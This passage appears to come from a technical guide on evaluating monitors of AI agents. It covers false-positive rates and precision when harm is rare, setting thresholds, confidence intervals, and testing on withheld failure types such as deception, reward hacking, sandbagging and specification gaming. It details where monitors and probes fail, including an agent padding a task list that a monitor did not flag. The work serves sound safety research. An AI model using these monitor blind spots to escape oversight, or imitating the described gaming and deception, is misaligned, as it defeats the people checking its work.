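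The 3.5% precision figure is only an illustration, because matched benign runs are poor evidence about ordinary traffic. If the false positive rate on ordinary traffic were ten times lower, precision would be 27%. Operators can find an upper limit on this rate without labelling anything, since there can't be more false alarms than flags. When OpenAI had models regenerate turns from its internal coding sessions, the monitor rated 0.01% of them as severity 3 and none as severity 4. Its false positive rate on that traffic, at a threshold of severity 3, was therefore at most about 0.01%, over 200 times lower than Kimi K3's. This doesn't make it the better monitor, because most internal coding work is plainly harmless and a monitor can also flag very little because it misses a lot.

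The mix of benign sessions can affect precision as much as the base rate does. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained flagged 11.8% of plainly benign sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 11.7% if all the benign sessions were plain ones, 3.9% if they were all hard negatives, and 7.6% with the mix in the test set. A precision figure is therefore of little use unless the tester describes the benign examples used to calculate it.

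The base rate and the false positive rate must also use the same unit. If one run in 1,000 contains a single harmful action, and runs average 50 actions, one action in 50,000 is harmful. The precision of a monitor that judges single actions depends on this lower base rate.

### The same problem in intrusion detection

Computer security researchers ran into this problem decades ago with software that searches logs for break-ins. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a hypothetical small computer network that logs a million records a day. The network has two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, so about one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion.

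Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same false positive rate, 58% of its alarms would be real. But at a false positive rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, even if it caught every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit how well such a system can perform. He doubted that even detectors with fixed rules could reach a false positive rate of one in 100,000 while catching at least half of the intrusions.

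He acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption, and operators of AI agents are similarly uncertain about what value to put into the formula. Testers can therefore report precision at several base rates, as Abbasi and colleagues do for 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. If serious failures occur in at most one run in 1,000, even the 1% base rate overstates the monitor's precision.

Axelsson also looked at what it means when a detector raises no alarm. When harm is rare, nearly every unflagged run is benign, however poor the monitor. At one harmful run in 1,000, Kimi K3 would miss 14% of the harmful runs, yet only about one in 6,900 of the runs it leaves unflagged would be harmful. With no monitor at all, the figure would be one in 1,000.

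### Setting the threshold on benign traffic

Operators who don't know the base rate can't aim for a particular precision, but they can still choose a false positive rate. *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on using weaker models to monitor stronger agents, treats this as an optimisation problem. If *S* is the suspicion score, θ the threshold and α the highest false positive rate the operator will accept, the aim is to

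maximise Pr(*S* ≥ θ | harmful) subject to Pr(*S* ≥ θ | benign) ≤ α.

To set the threshold, testers run the monitor on a large sample of benign transcripts and sort the scores. If the maximum false positive rate α is 0.1% and there are 20,000 transcripts, they choose the lowest threshold that at most 20 transcripts reach. At this threshold, they then measure recall on held-out harmful examples and check the false positive rate on a fresh set of benign transcripts.

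Choosing the threshold this way requires no harmful examples. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) favours defining the false-alarm limit on benign traffic because a deployer can meet it however common misuse is. This limit also makes the workload predictable. At α = 0.1%, 100,000 mostly benign runs produce about 100 false alarms whether one run in 1,000 is harmful or one in 100,000.

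Some monitors can't meet a strict limit on the false positive rate. If a monitor scores runs from 1 to 10 and gives a 10 to 3% of benign runs, every threshold that flags anything has a false positive rate of at least 3%. The benchmark paper calls this a saturation floor. Finer scores can lower this floor. When Abbasi and colleagues used an open-weight model as a monitor, they recorded the probability it assigned to the answer "true" instead of just its answer, which gave them many more possible thresholds.

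A threshold can also stop working when the traffic changes. Abbasi and colleagues trained a small neural network on sequences of tool calls and set its threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. On new transcripts from the same collection, it caught 68% and flagged 4.5% of the negatives. They then hid the names of all the tools, so that every tool looked new to the detector. At the same threshold, its false positive rate rose to 74%. Randomly hiding some tool names during training kept the rate between 5% and 7%. An off-the-shelf language model probably wouldn't fail this badly, because it can infer what an unfamiliar tool does from its name. Operators should still check a threshold on their own traffic before relying on it and again when they give the agent new tools.

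### What the area under the curve hides

False positive rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to AUROC, so the monitor with the higher AUROC can be the worse choice for an operator who needs a low false positive rate. In a made-up example, monitor A scores 1% of benign transcripts above every harmful one and ranks everything else perfectly, which gives it an AUROC of 0.99. Monitor B scores 80% of harmful transcripts above every benign one but can't distinguish the other 20% from benign transcripts, so its AUROC is 0.90. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the operator would catch no harmful transcripts with A and about 80% of them with B.

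Real monitors with nearly identical AUROCs can also differ a great deal at the thresholds people use. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a published monitor prompt that has a language model judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. They ran it on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in a tool's output is meant to redirect the agent. The AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B as the monitor and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. But when they used the yes-or-no verdicts that the prompt calls for, Llama flagged 17.3% of the benign runs and Claude flagged 3.8%. If 2% of runs contained attacks, precision would be 9.6% for Llama and 32% for Claude.

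The 32% figure is uncertain because there were only 392 benign runs, and its 95% interval is 20% to 59%. Precision would have been much lower, at 5.4%, on a second, synthetic benchmark, where Claude flagged 31.3% of the negatives.

### Choosing a summary number

How to rank monitors depends on what the operator needs. The table gives several summary numbers for three of the monitors from the Kimi K3 test. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the true negative rate, which is one minus the false positive rate.

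| Measure | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 85.8% | 92.5% | 48.5% |
| False positive rate | 2.4% | 31.5% | 3.1% |
| F1 on the balanced test | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Recall × true negative rate | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Precision at 1 harmful run in 1,000 | 3.5% | 0.29% | 1.5% |

Luna has the highest recall, and Kimi K3 comes first on every other measure. Luna beats DeepSeek on F1, balanced accuracy and the product of recall and the true negative rate, but DeepSeek has five times Luna's precision when harm is rare.

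On the balanced test, Luna caught 35 more harmful runs than Kimi K3 and raised 160 more false alarms, or fewer than five for each extra catch. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, Luna would raise about 4,300 extra false alarms for each extra catch. Some operators might accept that if a missed failure would be catastrophic, but few could read that many transcripts.

This comparison isn't entirely fair to Luna because it uses only one threshold for each monitor. With a stricter threshold, Luna might match or beat Kimi K3. To find out, testers would have to set both monitors to the same false positive rate and compare their recall.

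*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software for finding rare early tumours, warns that balanced accuracy can overstate how useful a model is. Balanced accuracy weights the false positive and false negative rates equally, but when nearly every case is healthy, even a low false positive rate can produce an unmanageable number of false alarms.

OpenAI's monitorability evaluations measure how well a monitor can infer something about an agent's behaviour, for instance from its written reasoning. They use a metric called g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as recall times the true negative rate. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero on g-mean², compared with 50% on balanced accuracy.

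But the product also treats the two rates symmetrically. A monitor with 98% recall and a false positive rate of 14.5% would score 0.84, the same as Kimi K3. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, its precision would be 0.7%, a fifth of Kimi K3's. This matters less for OpenAI's purpose, which is to compare how readable different agents' reasoning is, than it would for an operator choosing a monitor.

In some of OpenAI's tests, g-mean² isn't the plain product either. In an intervention test, researchers add a cue to the prompt, such as a hint towards a particular answer, and see whether the monitor can tell that the cue affected the agent. For any single response, they don't know whether the agent would have given the same answer anyway. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) gives the formula for this case as

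g-mean² = TPRₘ꜀ × √(TNR₀ × TNR₁),

where TNR₀ and TNR₁ are the true negative rates without and with the cue. TPRₘ꜀ takes the place of ordinary recall.

Suppose an agent gives the hinted answer 20% of the time without the hint and 60% of the time with it. The hint then accounts for at least 40 of those 60 percentage points, or two thirds of the hinted answers. If the monitor flags half of the hinted answers, TPRₘ꜀ is one half divided by two thirds, or 75%. This is the best case, in which every flag falls on an answer that the hint caused. In the worst case, the monitor flags all the answers that the agent would have given anyway and only a quarter of the ones the hint caused. Even unlimited data may not narrow this range of 25% to 75%. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes that, in general, TPRₘ꜀ is an upper bound on the recall researchers care about.

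The metric is also unreliable when the cue has little effect. In one of OpenAI's sandbagging tests, g-mean² appeared to fall late in a model's training. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced this to noise. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so the metric was counting failures to detect sandbagging that wasn't happening. OpenAI now uses 60% of the samples for each problem to decide whether the cue had a real effect and computes the score on the other 40%. Under this rule, too few valid problems remained late in training for OpenAI to report a score.

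Combining two rates into one score can also hide a change in one of them. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compared agents that received a subtle nudge with agents that were explicitly told to act on it. In one of its settings, the explicit instruction raised the detection rate by 11 percentage points but g-mean² by only 0.01.

Average precision, another common summary, averages the precision at every threshold, weighted by the extra recall gained there. It normally depends on the test set's base rate, but testers can put any base rate into the precision formula first, as Abbasi and colleagues do. At a 2% attack rate, their simple trained detector had an average precision of 0.23, compared with 0.09 for AlignmentCheck with Llama. Yet at thresholds that caught about 77% of attacks, AlignmentCheck was slightly more precise, at 8.3% against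 7.6%. The trained detector's advantage was at stricter thresholds that catch fewer attacks, so it would not help an operator who needs high recall.

For an operator, the most useful metric is usually recall at a stated false positive rate, reported with precision at a few plausible base rates. AUROC and g-mean² are better suited to research comparisons where nobody has to act on the flags.

### How many examples the rates need

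All of these numbers come from samples, and another sample would give somewhat different ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a rate *p* measured on *n* independent examples as

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

with a 95% confidence interval of *p* ± 1.96 SE. This works well for rates near the middle but poorly for rates close to zero, where false positive rates should be. A monitor with no false alarms would have a standard error of zero, as if it could never raise one. The Wilson interval is a standard alternative that avoids this:

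(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

Kimi K3's 13 false alarms in 547 benign runs give an interval of 1.4% to 4.0% for the false positive rate. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, precision could be anywhere from 2.1% to 5.8% across that interval. The interval for recall, 82.7% to 88.5%, moves precision only between 3.4% and 3.6%. A balanced test is therefore a poor design for estimating precision when harm is rare, and testers should spend most of their effort on collecting more benign runs.

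When a monitor makes no mistakes on a test set, testers can still calculate an upper limit on its error rate. If it catches all *n* harmful examples, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate, *m*, satisfies (1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05. For more than about 30 examples, *m* is close to 3/*n*.

| Harmful examples, all caught | Miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
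| 1,000 | 0.3% |

OpenAI reports monitorability results on as few as three positive examples outside its intervention tests. A monitor that misses most cases could still catch all three. Small samples are also a problem when testers divide their harmful examples by failure type, because a set of several hundred may contain only ten examples of some types.

A monitor that raises no false alarms on a test set can still have low precision in deployment. Abbasi and colleagues tested a text classifier that flagged none of 825 negative sessions, so its precision on their test was 100%. Its false positive rate could still be about 0.4%. At that rate, if one session in 1,000 were an attack and recall stayed at the measured 76%, its precision would be only about 16%.

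Measuring a low false positive rate takes a lot of data. To show that a monitor's rate is below 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 benign runs without a single false alarm. Even a monitor with a true rate of 0.05% would pass that test only 22% of the time. Estimating the rate itself takes more runs. With 30,000 runs, a monitor with a true rate of 0.1% would raise about 30 false alarms, which gives an interval of 0.07% to 0.14% for the rate. Narrowing this to within a fifth of the true value would take nearly 100,000 runs.

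Reviewers can count false alarms without labelling all 30,000 transcripts. Only a flagged run can be a false alarm, so they need to read only the flagged runs and exclude any that are really harmful. The unflagged runs count only towards the total, which a few undetected harmful runs would barely change. The main cost is then running the monitor. This shortcut doesn't work for recall, because the harmful runs that the monitor missed are among the unflagged runs, which nobody reads.

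Running the monitor again on the same examples is a poor substitute for testing it on more examples. OpenAI's 97.6% recall comes from 21 transcripts, each classified ten times, which is consistent with 205 correct verdicts out of 210. If all 210 verdicts were independent, the confidence interval would be about 94.5% to 99%. But the five misses could all have come from one difficult transcript, and another sample of 21 might contain several like it. Even if the monitor had caught all 21 every time, a true miss rate of 13% would still be plausible.

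Miller separates the error due to randomness in each example's verdicts from the error due to which examples ended up in the test. Repeats reduce only the first. In his illustration, where difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, unlimited repeats would remove two thirds of the variance, and ten would remove 60%. On those assumptions, OpenAI's 210 verdicts would leave about as much uncertainty as single verdicts on 52 different transcripts.

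### Runs of the same task

The intervals for Kimi K3 assume that its 547 benign runs are independent, but those runs come from only 116 tasks, an average of nearly five per task. If a task requires the agent to handle passwords, all runs of that task may look suspicious for the same reason. The screening of the benign runs showed this kind of clustering, as the nine runs in which the agent misused a database key came from only five tasks.

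The effect depends on how strongly the monitor's errors are correlated within a task. If each task has *m* runs and the correlation is ρ, then *n* runs are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

| Correlation within a task | Equivalent independent runs | 95% interval for Kimi K3's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 547 | 1.4% to 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 191 | 1.0% to 5.7% |
| 1 | 116 | 0.8% to 7.0% |

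Nobody has published the correlation for this test, but the raw verdicts would be enough to estimate it. Miller's clustered standard error does so directly. If *s* is 1 for a flagged run and 0 for an unflagged one, and *s̄* is the overall average, then

SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different runs from the same task. If errors tend to occur together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. On three question-answering benchmarks with related questions, Miller found clustered standard errors between 1.1 and 3.05 times as large as the ordinary ones. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, implements this calculation for language-model evaluations.

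Precision at a chosen base rate is a ratio that combines recall and the false positive rate, so its uncertainty is easier to estimate by resampling than by deriving a formula for its standard error. Testers draw 116 tasks at random from the 116 in the test, with replacement, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. Each time they draw a task, they include all its harmful and benign runs. They then recompute recall, the false positive rate and precision. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the values for each measure form its 95% confidence interval. Abbasi and colleagues did this for AgentDojo, with 117 groups of runs that shared a user task.

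Resampling can't produce errors that the test didn't contain. If a monitor raises no false alarms in the test, every resample will also have none, and the interval will have no width. Testers can then use the calculation for error-free results, counting tasks instead of runs to be cautious. No false alarms across 116 tasks would still allow a false positive rate of up to about 2.5%. Resampling also can't show how the monitor would do on kinds of work unlike those in the test.

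When two monitors read the same transcripts, testers should compare them run by run. The same runs tend to be difficult for both, and that difficulty cancels out in the difference. Luna's recall was 6.7 percentage points higher than Kimi K3's. Treating the two results as separate experiments gives an interval of 3.0 to 10.4 points for the difference. If the monitors' verdicts had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would narrow to 4.1 to 9.3 points. Both intervals again assume independent runs. To account for runs that share a task as well, testers can calculate the difference between the monitors within each resample.

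## Testing on failure types withheld from training

Adding transcripts to a test narrows the confidence interval for recall, but the estimate still applies only to the failure types in the test. Testers can't collect examples of failure types that nobody has thought of, so they withhold a known type from training and test the monitor on that instead.

New examples of a failure type used in training are a weaker test because they have so much in common with the training examples. A classifier trained on insecure code can learn which functions and phrases such code tends to contain, and new samples will contain them too. It can therefore do well on those samples without learning anything that applies to other kinds of harm.

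*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran et al., 2026) is a benchmark of coding-agent runs built from 127 incident patterns, with some incident templates kept back for a final test. On 108 harmful and 108 benign runs from these templates, a monitor based on GPT-4.1-mini had a recall of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 5.6%. The incidents were new, but they came from the same six categories as the development data, such as data theft and privilege escalation. The same monitor did worse on the 1,278 development runs, where it caught only 62% of the harmful runs and flagged 36.4% of the benign ones. Felicia and colleagues attribute this to unusually difficult benign runs in the development set, which could explain the false alarms but not the lower recall.

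### The protocol

The procedure resembles cross-validation, except that each round withholds a whole failure type instead of a random sample of transcripts.

1. Sort the harmful transcripts into types, and fix the sorting rule before looking at any monitor's results.
2. Pick one type and remove it from everything that shapes the monitor: the training data, the wording of the prompt, any worked examples in the prompt, and the data for choosing between candidate prompts.
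3. Train or tune the monitor on the remaining types and on benign transcripts.
4. Set the threshold on separate benign transcripts, for example at a false positive rate of 1%.
5. Run the monitor on the withheld type, on new examples of the familiar types, and on fresh benign transcripts, including some from the same tasks as the withheld type.
6. Repeat from step 2 with each of the other types.
7. Report recall for each withheld type, the average and the lowest.

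Each round produces a different monitor, so testers have to set a new threshold each time. They set it on benign data because tuning it on the withheld type would leak information about that type into the test. They then use the fresh benign transcripts to check whether the false positive rate stays as low on unfamiliar tasks. Without this check, a monitor that flagged everything unfamiliar would appear to generalise perfectly.

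Kramár and colleagues followed a similar procedure in the test where some of their probes missed nearly every attack in a long prompt. They had trained those probes on multi-turn conversations but not on very long prompts, and had set thresholds only on short prompts. All their harmful examples were still cyberattack requests, so they withheld a format rather than a failure type.

If *r*ₖ is the recall on type *k* when that type is withheld, and there are *K* types, the two summary figures are

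average recall = (1/*K*) Σ *r*ₖ

worst-type recall = min *r*ₖ.

In deployment, the failure types will occur in some unknown proportions *w*ₖ, and overall recall will be Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ. The plain average equals this only in special cases, such as when every type is equally common. Overall recall will be at least the worst-type recall whatever the proportions are, provided that the examples are representative and no untested types occur, since recall on those could be lower.

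An average can also hide failure types that a monitor misses entirely. StepShield tested a set of hand-written behavioural rules that caught 24% of harmful runs overall but none of those involving privilege escalation or resource hijacking (for example, using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency).

The lowest recall across failure types can be misleading when there are few examples of each, because one type may score low by chance. If a monitor's true recall were 80% on each of ten types and testers had ten examples of each, there would be a 72% chance of measuring recall of 60% or less on at least one type.

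A low recall on the withheld type is easier to interpret alongside the recall of the same model before training and that of a monitor trained with examples of the type. The first comparison shows whether training helped or hurt on that type. If the monitor trained with examples also misses most cases, the type is hard to detect or badly labelled, and the low recall is weak evidence about generalisation.

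After the rotation, the operator will normally deploy a monitor trained on every failure type. The test measured how well monitors built in the same way handle a type that their developers left out of training, but it did not measure this final monitor.

### How the grouping decides what counts as new

Testers can make a withheld failure type more or less familiar by changing how they sort examples into types. *Rift* (2026) trained a deception probe on a small Qwen model using lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested it on lies about another, such as science. All six transfers between subjects had an AUROC of 1.000, which is perfect generalisation if lies about each subject count as a separate failure type. But the examples shared a template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. As a stricter test, the paper proposes training on one format of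 deception and testing on another.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, grouped examples by the kind of deception. One dataset contained false answers that the model gave because it was instructed to lie. Another contained deception by characters in role-play, and a third contained statements that contradicted what the model appeared to believe. The table gives the AUROC for probes on the largest model, Gemma 3 27B.

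| Trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Across four model sizes, 11 of the 24 transfers between kinds had an AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. An AUROC of 0.15 means the probe usually gave the honest response the higher score. Reversing its scores would make it fairly accurate, but an operator would need labelled examples of the new kind to know that.

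The prompts probably contributed to these failures. In the instructed-lies dataset, 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" answers were correct, because the model had failed to lie or had not tried. The probes detected these as well as the real lies, so they may have been detecting the instruction to deceive. Each dataset prompts the model differently, and a probe that had learned to recognise one kind of prompt would fail on the others even if the model represented deception the same way in every dataset.

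Changing the definition of harm can create a new failure type even when the task stays the same. *hacktrace* (2026) tests monitors on programming problems where the model writing the code could edit the tests. Monitors trained to detect successful exploits scored 0.882 to 0.987 on those, but only 0.133 to 0.650 on attempts to take a shortcut, successful or not. Training on attempts raised the scores to 0.962 to 0.998. Many taxonomies would put both under "reward hacking", so testers using one of them would not have treated attempts as a withheld type.

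Holding out a dataset is also different from holding out a failure type. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined eleven public datasets on reward hacking and sorted the behaviour into six categories. They fine-tuned detectors while holding out each of six sources in turn, and training improved average AUROC on five of the six held-out sources. This is encouraging for an operator whose traffic will differ from the training data in style and format. But several sources contain the same categories, such as gaming an automated check, so the detector had usually been trained on other examples of the failure types it was tested on.

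Testers should publish the rule they used to sort failures into types along with the results, and ideally report recall under both a fine and a coarse grouping. If recall is high when they withhold only "hardcoding test answers" from training but low when they withhold all reward hacking, the monitor can probably handle variations on a known failure but not a new kind. They should also keep the agent, the tasks and the transcript format as similar as possible across failure types. Otherwise, a drop in recall may be due to a change in one of these rather than the new failure type.

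### AutoMonitor-Bench and its transfer experiment

*AutoMonitor-Bench* is the most detailed public test of this question for language-model monitors. It contains one harmful and one benign sample for each request, with 1,505 of each across three categories.

- **Safety and permission violations** (1,172 samples) are mostly overt. They include harmful answers to harmful questions and insecure code.
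- **Sycophancy and bias** (962 samples) covers answers swayed by a misleading cue, such as a user claiming to be certain of a wrong answer. The researchers kept a case only if the model answered correctly without the cue and switched to the suggested wrong answer with it.
- **Specification gaming** (876 samples) means achieving apparent success while violating the intent of the task. The researchers added temptations to existing tasks, such as a bonus for finishing today, and kept a response as harmful only if two reviewers agreed that it gamed the task.

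Most samples are answers to a single request, so the benchmark says little about long agent runs.

The researchers prompted 22 models, 12 proprietary and 10 open-source, to act as monitors. The correlation between miss rate and false alarm rate was −0.54, so models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. This would happen if the models differed mainly in how readily they flag things. But the correlation accounts for only about 29% of the variance, so some monitors were better than others.

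Results varied by category. The next table gives the miss rate, then the false alarm rate, for four of the models when asked for a plain yes or no.

| Monitor | Safety violations | Sycophancy and bias | Specification gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% / 29% | 29% / 25% | 18% / 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% / 47% | 33% / 21% | 10% / 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% / 40% | 24% / 18% | 21% / 55% |
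| Qwen3-14B | 14% / 52% | 49% / 14% | 38% / 47% |

GPT-4o-mini had its highest miss rate on safety violations, while the other three monitors had theirs on sycophancy, so testers can't assume that different monitors share the same weakest failure type. The low miss rates on specification gaming also overstate how well the monitors distinguish it from benign behaviour. DeepSeek-V3 caught 90% of it but flagged 65% of the benign answers to the same requests.

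Changing the prompt mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. When GPT-4o-mini had to quote evidence for its verdict, its miss rate on specification gaming fell from 18% to 5%, but its false alarm rate rose from 50% to 68%.

The researchers then tested whether training on failures that are easy to collect helps with failures that aren't. They assembled 153,581 training samples and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on different subsets. None of the subsets contained examples of specification gaming.

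Training on safety violations in code cut the miss rate on new examples of the same kind from 0.59 to 0.00, with a false alarm rate of 0.03. The same training raised the miss rate on specification gaming in code from 0.49 to 0.86. Training on question-answering examples of sycophancy reduced misses almost everywhere, but the monitor flagged most of what it read, with false alarm rates of 0.64 to 0.93. Training on the full dataset improved detection of safety violations and lowered false alarms overall, but left the miss rate on specification gaming in code at 0.70.

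These results are strong evidence that recall on a familiar failure type does not predict recall on a new one. An operator who tested only on code safety violations would have expected the monitor to catch almost every failure.

It is less clear that training made the monitor worse at recognising specification gaming. The researchers repeated the experiment on the larger Qwen3-8B and published both error rates for it.

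| Qwen3-8B monitor | Gaming in code: recall | Gaming in code: false alarms | Gaming in questions: recall | Gaming in questions: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 57% | 47% | 63% | 13% |
| Trained on code safety violations | 10% | 1.0% | 44% | 0.2% |
| Trained on sycophancy questions | 85% | 79% | 88% | 21% |
| Trained on the full dataset | 22% | 0.7% | 58% | 0.9% |

The untrained model caught 57% of the gaming in code but flagged 47% of the benign code, which is only slightly better than flagging at random. After training on the full dataset, it caught much less of the gaming in code and raised almost no false alarms. On the question-answering tasks, the same training cut false alarms from 13% to 0.9% while recall fell only from 63% to 58%, a change most operators would welcome.

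Much of the rise in misses may therefore come from the trained monitors flagging less of everything. Each monitor gave only a yes or no, so they can't be compared at the same false positive rate. Setting the threshold on benign data, as in step 4 of the protocol, would settle this. The low false alarm rates are also imprecise because the whole gaming category has only 438 benign samples, so 0.7% and 0.9% can each represent no more than three false alarms.

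The experiment also lacks a monitor trained on specification gaming itself, so we can't tell how much of the 70% miss rate is due to the type being unfamiliar and how much is due to it being hard to detect. Averaging over all six test groups would hide the problem. The 8B monitor trained on the full dataset had an average recall of 70%, but its worst-group recall was 22%.

### Probes on data unlike their training data

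Probes take little compute to train, so researchers have more often tested how well they transfer to new data. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, using only examples written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical records, mental health conversations and tool use. The mean AUROC across these datasets was above 0.91, but recall at a 1% false positive rate was only 43%.

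The probes transferred well from synthetic to mostly real text, but they had to detect the same thing, high stakes, in every dataset. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the definition of high stakes didn't change either. The result supports using synthetic data to detect a known concern, but it is much weaker evidence that probes would detect a concern missing from the training data.

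McKenzie and colleagues also found that adding 32 labelled examples from the deployment data improved the probes significantly, and that with more examples the probes outperformed the best prompted monitor. Operators may therefore be able to repair a probe soon after someone notices a new kind of failure.

Later studies changed the behaviour as well as the text. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B using role-play scenarios in which the model deceives someone. They tested it on three other datasets, two about insider trading and one about sandbagging.

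| Tested on | AUROC of the role-play probe |
|---|---|
| Insider trading, "confirm" dataset | 0.874 |
| Insider trading, "report" dataset | 0.706 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 |

Probes trained directly on these datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the model's activations contained the information, but the role-play probe had learned to rely on the wrong parts of them.

To look for parts of the role-play activations that generalise better, Yoo and Skapars broke the activations down into principal components, the directions along which they vary most. For each new dataset, they searched for a small set of components that worked well on it, then trained the probe on role-play using only those. This raised the AUROC to 0.929 on the insider trading "report" dataset and 0.832 on sandbagging. These results show what is possible in principle, but an operator couldn't use this method for an unforeseen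 failure because the search needs labelled examples from the new dataset.

They also tried a method that needs no such examples. A language model read the role-play texts that scored highest and lowest on each component and judged whether the contrast would apply elsewhere. Using only the components it rated highest gave 0.881 on the "report" dataset but 0.662 on sandbagging, which is still poor.

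More varied training data can fix some failures to generalise. Kumar's probes had a near-perfect AUROC on ordinary text, but on the 27B model they fell to chance when the responses were in unusual styles such as slang or verse. After training on four styles, probes on the 4B and 27B models had average AUROCs of 0.979 and 0.983 on four unseen styles. However, these tests changed the style of the responses and kept the kind of deception the same.

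One probe may not be enough to detect different kinds of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, compared with 0.108 when they matched a probe to each type of deception. The larger gain is an upper limit, because they chose the matches after seeing the results. They recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception concern them and deploy a probe for each. That makes sense for known threats, but it provides no probe for kinds of deception that nobody has listed.

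### Do these results apply to large prompted monitors?

There is a serious objection to generalising from these experiments to all monitors. A probe learns what harm is from a few thousand examples, and the fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model started with limited knowledge. A large language model has already been trained on vast amounts of text about fraud, sabotage, hacking and cheating, including research on AI misbehaviour, so hardly any failure type is new to it in the way that specification gaming was new to the fine-tuned Qwen models. On this view, testing small trained classifiers on withheld types measures a weakness that large prompted monitors don't have.

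Some evidence supports this. In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), GPT-5.4, prompted to rate how suspicious a run looked, separated reward hacking from legitimate runs with an AUROC of 0.97. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 82% of the hacks, but 44% without the agent's commentary. Quan and colleagues tested six models with no extra training, and the best had an AUROC of 0.962. Four of the six correctly classified at least 98% of the examples involving reward tampering, in which a model alters the code that scores it.

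Felicia and colleagues removed each category's worked examples from a monitor's prompt in turn and measured the rate at which its detections came within three steps of the harmful action. The average drop was only 0.02. But the prompt also included a list of categories, so the monitor may still have had a description of the withheld one. The researchers also compared each result with the average for all categories, not with the result for the same category before its examples were removed. On their final test set, the rate ranged from 0.72 to 1.00 between categories, so ordinary differences in difficulty could easily hide the effect of withholding.

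The main reply to the objection is that a monitor that can recognise an action may still not flag it. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, tested this with an invented bookkeeping task. An agent had to reconcile a list of orders, and its visible score was the share of listed orders it had marked complete. It could cheat by deleting difficult orders from the list or by marking orders complete without doing the work. The monitors' prompts described both exploits.

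The agent could also exploit the score in a way that no prompt mentioned, by adding orders nobody had asked for and completing them. If it had completed two of four required orders, adding and completing two extra ones would raise its score from 50% to 67%.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught all ten scripted examples of the two known exploits and raised no false alarms on ten honest runs. It flagged none of five runs with the padded list, and none of 25 more in a replication. One version of the prompt defined manipulation as anything that raised the visible score without corresponding progress, but this did not help. In 16 of its 20 judgements on the first five runs, Gemini accurately described the extra orders but treated them as a sign of an incomplete task. All its suspicion scores on those runs were 0.10 or below, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a slightly lower threshold would not have caught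 them.

The smaller Llama 3.1 8B flagged all 25 padded runs in the replication and none of 25 honest lookalikes, but its explanations described things that hadn't happened. In the earlier runs, for example, it wrongly reported that the agent had removed required orders. When Kezendirane gave it additional structured evidence, it also flagged 15 of the 25 honest runs. Testers should therefore read a monitor's explanations on withheld types before concluding that it has correctly identified the failure.

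The test used one task, scripted runs and an inexpensive monitor with minimal reasoning, so it doesn't show that the best current models would fail in the same way. The label is also debatable, because the agent completed the extra orders correctly and some reviewers might call that wasted effort instead of cheating. No prompt named the padding exploit, so the test can't establish that Gemini didn't flag it because it was unlisted. The cause could also have been this particular exploit or its label.

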